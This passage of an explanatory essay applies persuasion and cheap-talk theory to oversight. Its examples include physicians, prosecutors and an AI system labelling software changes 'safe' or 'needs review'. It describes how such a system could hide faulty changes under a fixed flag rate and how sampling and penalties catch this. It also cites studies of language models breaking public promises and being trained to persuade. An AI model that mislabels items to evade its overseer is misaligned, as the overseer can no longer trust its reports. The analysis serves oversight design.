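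Some physicians don't need even that record. Xiang estimates that the patient's scepticism constrains 73% of physicians when they recommend surgery. The rest already recommend it exactly when they would choose it themselves, and their patients are willing to agree, so these physicians have no reason to deviate and cheap talk would be enough.

The data offer some support for the idea that patients discount biased advice. Xiang's model predicts that if physicians kept all the revenue they generated instead of 20%, surgery would rise by 18% among less insured patients and 23% among more insured ones. When another region made this change in 2016, surgery rose by 21% in a random selection of departments. A version of the model without sceptical patients did not match that figure. This is evidence for obedience, which holds both under full commitment and when the receiver sees only the message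 shares.

Physicians in Xiang's model refrain from swapping patients because Xiang assumes that a physician's payoff is her patient's benefit plus a financial reward that doesn't depend on that benefit. Operating on the patient who needs surgery less can then only make the physician worse off. Xiang's analysis is therefore not evidence that real physicians would refrain from swapping. The reform changed how much physicians earned from surgery in general, whereas Lin and Liu's condition concerns whether they would rather operate on the patients who need it most.

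That preference could be weak. By Xiang's estimate, an average physician gives up $1 of her own pay to save a patient about $8. Suppose a patient would gain $8 more from surgery than another, but operating on him involved extra effort or risk that the physician valued at over $1, perhaps because severe cases are harder to operate on. She would then prefer the milder case, and the payoffs would resemble the used-car seller's. Xiang finds that surgery and drug treatment differ little in effort and risk for the physician, but her preference here depends on how the effort and risk of surgery vary between patients.

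### Why message counts can't test the theory

A researcher who sees only the share of each message faces the same limits as the receiver. A dealer who keeps her promise, one who sells only bad cars, and one who hands out passes at random can all produce the same record, no matter how long the record is.

To test the theory, a researcher needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the sender's label. This might be a later exam that someone else marks, for grades under a fixed curve, or subsequent defaults, for credit ratings. But a student who gets a job because of an A may learn more than one who gets a C and no job, so later performance may partly reflect the grade itself. In other cases the receiver never observes quality, as when a buyer refuses a car and doesn't find out whether it was good.

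Even if labels matched quality perfectly, the reason would be unclear. The sender might prefer to sort honestly, or she might gain from a swap but dislike lying or fear discovery. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to observe a change in how much more the sender gains when a good case gets a favourable response than when a bad one does. For a school, this difference would change if employers began to pay it a bonus for each strong student they hired. A bonus for every student hired, strong or weak, would make the school more eager to place students but would not change what it gains from a swap.

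## What an overseer can conclude from report statistics

A credible rule can still be useless to the receiver. In the prosecutor's and the school's cases, where published frequencies work as well as a binding promise, the receiver is no better off than if he had read nothing.

### What the receiver gains

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge gets a payoff of 1 for each correct verdict. Without a report, he acquits everyone and gets 70 of every 100 verdicts right. Under the prosecutor's 60% rule, he rightly convicts 30 defendants, wrongly convicts another 30 and rightly acquits 40, so he again gets 70 right. In Lin and Liu's school example, the employer gains 30 from the strong students he hires and loses 30 on the weak ones, so he nets zero, the same as if he hired nobody.

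The table gives average payoffs per case, calculated from the payoffs in the two examples.

| | No information | Sender's best credible rule | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Prosecutor | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Employer | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| School | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Publishing the message frequencies gives the sender the power that a binding promise would, and she uses it to take the whole gain for herself.

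The receiver ends up no better or worse off than without the reports because he has only two actions and the sender always wants the one he wouldn't take by default. She keeps adding undeserving cases until he is about to refuse. He gains if she stops sooner, as some of Xiang's physicians do when they stop recommending surgery before their patients would refuse it.

A receiver with more options can also do better. In the earlier example with jobs and internships, the employer is better off because the school can't commit. His total payoff is 120 without information, because he offers all 120 students an internship, and it is also 120 under the school's full-commitment optimum. Under the school's best credible rule it is 160, because that rule identifies 40 weak students he can reject, each of whom would have lowered his payoff by 1 as an intern.

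A single receiver who knows the rule can never do worse than with no information, since he can ignore the reports, but a group can. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes three voters and a proposal that gives one of them a payoff of 1.1 and each of the others a payoff of −1. Each voter is equally likely to be the winner. A politician who wants the proposal to pass reveals only the name of one loser. The other two each have an even chance of winning, so they expect to gain 0.05 and outvote the third. The proposal always passes, and each voter loses 0.3 on average, whereas without information all three would have voted no.

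### When the overseer sets the quota

In these examples the sender chose how often to use each message. The receiver does better if he chooses. Suppose the employer announces that he will believe the school's grades only at a particular pass rate. The school still prefers to pass its strong students, so it fills the quota with them first. Calculated per student, the results are:

| Pass rate the employer accepts | Strong students who pass, per hundred | Weak students who pass, per hundred | Employer's payoff | School's payoff |
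|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 45% | 30 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.90 |

The employer's best quota is 30%, the share of students who are strong. The school then reveals which students are strong and accepts a payoff of 0.6, because it would get nothing if he ignored its grades. This works only if the school believes he would ignore grades that miss the quota. If it passed 35% instead, he would still gain 0.25 by hiring those who passed, so the school might pass 35% and expect him to hire them. A regulator who can send back any batch with the wrong number of passes doesn't have this problem.

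With a 30% quota for "guilty" labels, the prosecutor gets 30 convictions whichever defendants she names. If k of the 30 are guilty, the judge is right about 40 + 2k defendants. He is right about all 100 if she names the 30 who are guilty. If she draws names at random, he is right about 58 on average, which is worse than the 70 he gets by acquitting everyone. He does at least as well as acquitting everyone only if at least half of the people she names are guilty, and the quota can't ensure this because she doesn't care which defendants are convicted.

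The same quota fails with the used-car seller, who would fill it with bad cars. Changing the quota doesn't help, because Lin and Liu's result that no car sells holds for every pass rate.

Setting a quota resembles raising the standard of proof. If the prosecutor had to commit to a visible rule and the judge convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.75, then out of every 100 defendants she would label 30 guilty and 10 innocent ones "guilty", and he would decide 90 cases correctly. A 40% quota on "guilty" labels gives him the same result if she names the guilty first. Alonso and Câmara find a similar effect in voting, where requiring more votes for approval can induce the politician to provide better information. However, the judge must know the rule behind the messages to apply a standard of proof, whereas he can enforce a quota just by counting labels, though he then relies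 on the prosecutor to sort the cases.

### A system that labels items "safe" or "needs review"

Lin and Liu's model can describe an AI system that labels items for a human overseer, provided that training has given the system something like a payoff. Lin and Liu do not discuss AI themselves. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose the system screens 1,000 software changes, of which 100 are faulty, and labels each one "safe" or "needs review". The overseer sees only the flag rate (the share labelled "needs review") and must decide whether to let the "safe" changes through unread. Compared with reading everything, he gains 1 for each sound change he lets through and loses 18 for each faulty one, so he should let a change through only if the chance that it is faulty is at most 1 in 19. Without labels that chance is 1 in 10, so he reads them all.

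If the system gained from every change that went unread and could commit to its own flagging rule, it would flag 50 of the faulty changes and pass the other 50 along with the sound ones. The overseer would save 900 and lose 900, for a net payoff of zero. He does better to demand a flag rate of 10%, the share of changes that are faulty. If he trusts the labels and f of the resulting 100 flags are on faulty changes, his payoff is 19f − 1,000, which ranges from −1,000 when the system flags only sound changes to 900 when it flags every faulty one.

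Which of these he gets depends on what the system gains from a "safe" label:

| What the system gains from | "Safe" on a sound change | "Safe" on a faulty change | Its total if it flags all the faulty changes | Its total if it flags only sound ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals as such | 1 | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| Mostly sound changes passing | 2 | 1 | 1,800 | 1,700 |
| Mostly faulty changes passing | 1 | 2 | 900 | 1,000 |

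A system that gains equally from every approval, whether or not the approved item has faults, is in the same position as the prosecutor. It has no incentive to swap labels, but it also has no incentive to work to find faults. A small reward for each flag that reviewers confirm would give it an incentive to find them.

A system is like the school if it gains most when the changes that pass are sound, as it might if its reward depends on how well the software runs afterwards. An overseer can keep such a system's reports honest by checking only the flag rate.

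If the system gains most when faulty changes pass, the overseer should ignore its labels and read every change, whatever the flag rate. The system can have this incentive without a sinister motive. Suppose it also wrote the changes, and each one that is eventually accepted is worth 10 to it, sound or faulty, minus 1 if a review delays it. Reviewers accept the sound changes it flags, which earns it 9 for each, and reject the faulty ones, which earns it nothing. A "safe" label is then worth 1 more than a flag on a sound change and 10 more on a faulty one. Although the system seems to care only about approvals, the review gives it the same payoffs as the car seller.

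Reviews of the flagged changes can reveal how many faulty changes were reported as "safe". If the overseer knows that 100 changes are faulty and his reviewers find only 20 of them among the flagged changes, he can work out that the other 80 were reported as "safe". He couldn't work this out from the flag rate alone.

### What the overseer has to know besides the count

To rely on a flag rate alone, the overseer has to know what happens to an item after each label, because that determines what the system gains by swapping labels between items. He also needs to know how those gains differ between good and bad items. Accuracy on past test items isn't enough if the system gained nothing from swaps during the test. The overseer also has to know his own stakes, since a "safe" label that is wrong 3% of the time is good enough for a change that causes a loss of 18 if it fails, but not for one that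 causes a loss of 100.

The base rate is harder to track because it moves. Suppose the share of faulty changes rises from 10% to 15% while the quota stays at 10%. Even a system that prefers to pass sound changes now has to call 50 faulty ones "safe". The overseer saves 850 and loses 900, so reading everything would be slightly better. If the share drops to 5%, the system has to flag 50 sound changes, and the overseer only has to read those 50 unnecessarily.

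The overseer should set the quota too high rather than too low, because a missed fault does much more harm than a wasted review. With a quota of 15%, this system gives him 850 whether the share of faulty changes is 5%, 10% or 15%. Extra flags don't help against a system that prefers to pass faulty changes, because it would use them on sound changes.

If the overseer instead lets the flag rate vary, he can't interpret it. Out of 1,000 changes, he would see a 10% rate if the system flagged all of 100 faulty changes, or half of 200. If the rate rises to 15%, there may be more faults, or the system may have become more cautious. Asking the system how many faults there are doesn't help either, because a system that gains from approvals would say faults are rare so that it could label more changes "safe".

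The overseer therefore needs an independent estimate of the base rate. The obvious way to get one is to have someone examine a random sample of the changes. Each change in the sample already has a label, so he can also compare the labels with the examiner's findings, which gives him evidence beyond the label frequencies.

### Checking a sample of reports against the truth

Suppose the system that prefers to pass faulty changes has labeled 900 changes "safe", including all 100 faulty ones. If the overseer examines 20 of those 900 at random, he has about a 90% chance of finding at least one fault. He has to be able to recognize a fault, but he doesn't have to know what the system gains or how common faults are.

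Sampling can also deter the swap. If the overseer examines a tenth of the "safe" labels and imposes a penalty of 10 for each fault he finds, the system loses 1 on average for each fault it hides. That equals its gain from the swap, so honest labelling becomes credible. The fixed flag rate is still useful alongside sampling. Without it, the penalty would have to be 20, because the system could change a flag to "safe" without giving up a "safe" label elsewhere.

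Utah is trying a version of this with AI prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026, Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the state approved an acne-treatment system from Nolla Health, with three stages of physician review. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) says two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the final stage, a physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the sample review as weekly rather than monthly.

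To advance a stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These targets concern individual cases, so the system couldn't meet them by issuing the right number of prescriptions to the wrong patients. But they are not very strict over 100 patients. If physicians agreed with 90% of its prescriptions in the long run, it would still have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. If it seriously harmed one patient in a hundred on average, it would have a 37% chance of harming none of the first hundred.

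Checking a sample of cases instead of every case gives up some protection. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 20 of them are wrong. A 10% sample will find two of the 20 on average, and will miss all of them about 12% of the time. That is good enough to estimate an error rate, but most of the wrong prescriptions will go unchecked. The rule that physicians must review every side effect helps with errors that cause visible harm.

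An older Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, shows how little an overseer can learn from the totals. It launched in January 2026, according to TechTarget. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that during the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the rest to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals. They considered 69% of the clinical escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

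If the figures for clinical escalations held for all 28% of requests that the system escalated, then out of a hundred requests the physicians would have questioned between six and seven of the system's renewals and renewed nearly nine of its escalations. They would have renewed about 74 requests at first reading, compared with the system's 72. An observer who saw only these totals would see almost perfect agreement, although the physicians and the system disagreed about roughly 15 requests.

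Doctronic's co-chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more renewals. An overseer could not tell from a higher renewal rate whether the additional approvals went to the patients whose escalations the physicians had found too cautious. Someone would have to review the cases again to find out.

These reviews are also limited because physicians can be wrong. When the first physician asked for more information about a renewal, a second reviewed the case and usually disagreed with the request. If either physician's approval counts, agreement on renewals rises from 91% to 97%. Disagreements also differ in importance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page on the pilot's early progress, says that Doctronic sorted them by medical risk and reported none above "minor-to-moderate".

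The reviewers' independence matters as much here as the car inspector's did. Doctronic's own physicians produced its agreement figures, and the state has since started an independent review. Nolla's chief medical adviser belongs to the physician team that oversees its pilot. The state's contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows the company to give state-vetted auditors de-identified patient-level data for statistical validation. Those auditors could recheck individual cases instead of relying on the company's totals.

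A receiver who learns the truth about enough past cases can work out the reporting rule. He has reason to do so with AI senders, because *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier language models easily break public promises for self-interest. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a receiver who infers a committed sender's rule from repeated interactions. The sender loses less from his uncertainty when she uses few messages and his best responses to them are clearly different. In the paper's safety-alert example, the rules that worked best when citizens had to infer them used fewer signals than the ones she would use if citizens already knew the rule. An overseer who can choose the labels might prefer "safe" and "needs review" to a ten-point scale, since he would need fewer checks to learn what each label means.

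### How language models behave as senders

All of this assumes that an AI system will find and use a profitable deviation. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game, in which the sender wants the receiver to overestimate a number between 0 and 1 by a fixed amount, called the bias. With the largest bias tested, 0.12, a sender can in theory convey only which of two intervals contains the number.

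The models revealed far more than they would in the most informative equilibrium. They typically reported the true number plus their bias, so a model with a bias of 0.12 that saw 0.40 would report 0.52. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 reveals everything, messages at the largest bias averaged 0.82, compared with 0.18 in that equilibrium. (This average and the description of typical reports exclude one model, which too often ignored the required format.) Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

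An overseer could catch this kind of exaggeration from the distribution of reports alone. The true numbers average 0.5, so reports that average 0.62 show a bias of 0.12, even if nobody has announced it. But the overseer would miss a model that swapped its reports of high and low numbers, because the average would stay at 0.5.

Lack of ability only partly explains the models' openness. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium had, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and condition. The other models did so in at most 0.5%. So the reasoning models could often work out the strategic message but didn't use it until they were given a hint. This is only slightly reassuring for an overseer, since a developer's instructions or further training could supply the same hint.

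Cheng and You (2025) found in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* that training can make models better at persuasion. In their experiments, one language model, the sender, tried to move another, the receiver, towards a given position on a disputed claim. The sender's score depended only on the receiver's final position. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 achieved larger gains. A small model trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each successful shift, reached a level comparable to much larger models, and its improvement carried over to receivers it had not trained against.

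These senders have the same kind of payoff as the prosecutor, so they could not gain from reshuffling their messages if the distribution were fixed. But Cheng and You did not fix the distribution in training. The sender saw the state before it wrote, and the receiver did not change during training, so it could not learn to distrust a sender whose habits had changed. The results therefore show that training can teach a model to persuade a fixed receiver, but they are weaker evidence of how the model would fare against an overseer who keeps records and adjusts.

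*Information Bargaining* (2025) compared five language models with published theory in 62 persuasion settings and kept for further tests only the two that matched it closely enough, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. A weaker model might overlook a profitable swap that a stronger one would find, so a labelling rule that held up with one model may fail after an upgrade.

Neither Hasani Balyani and colleagues nor Cheng and You fixed how often a model could send each message, so they did not test Lin and Liu's condition. The proposed experiment with red and blue balls would test it if language models played the sender and labelled software changes instead of balls. The experiment would be worth running both with and without a hint that labels can be swapped, because the reasoning models in the cheap-talk game changed their messages a lot when given a hint.
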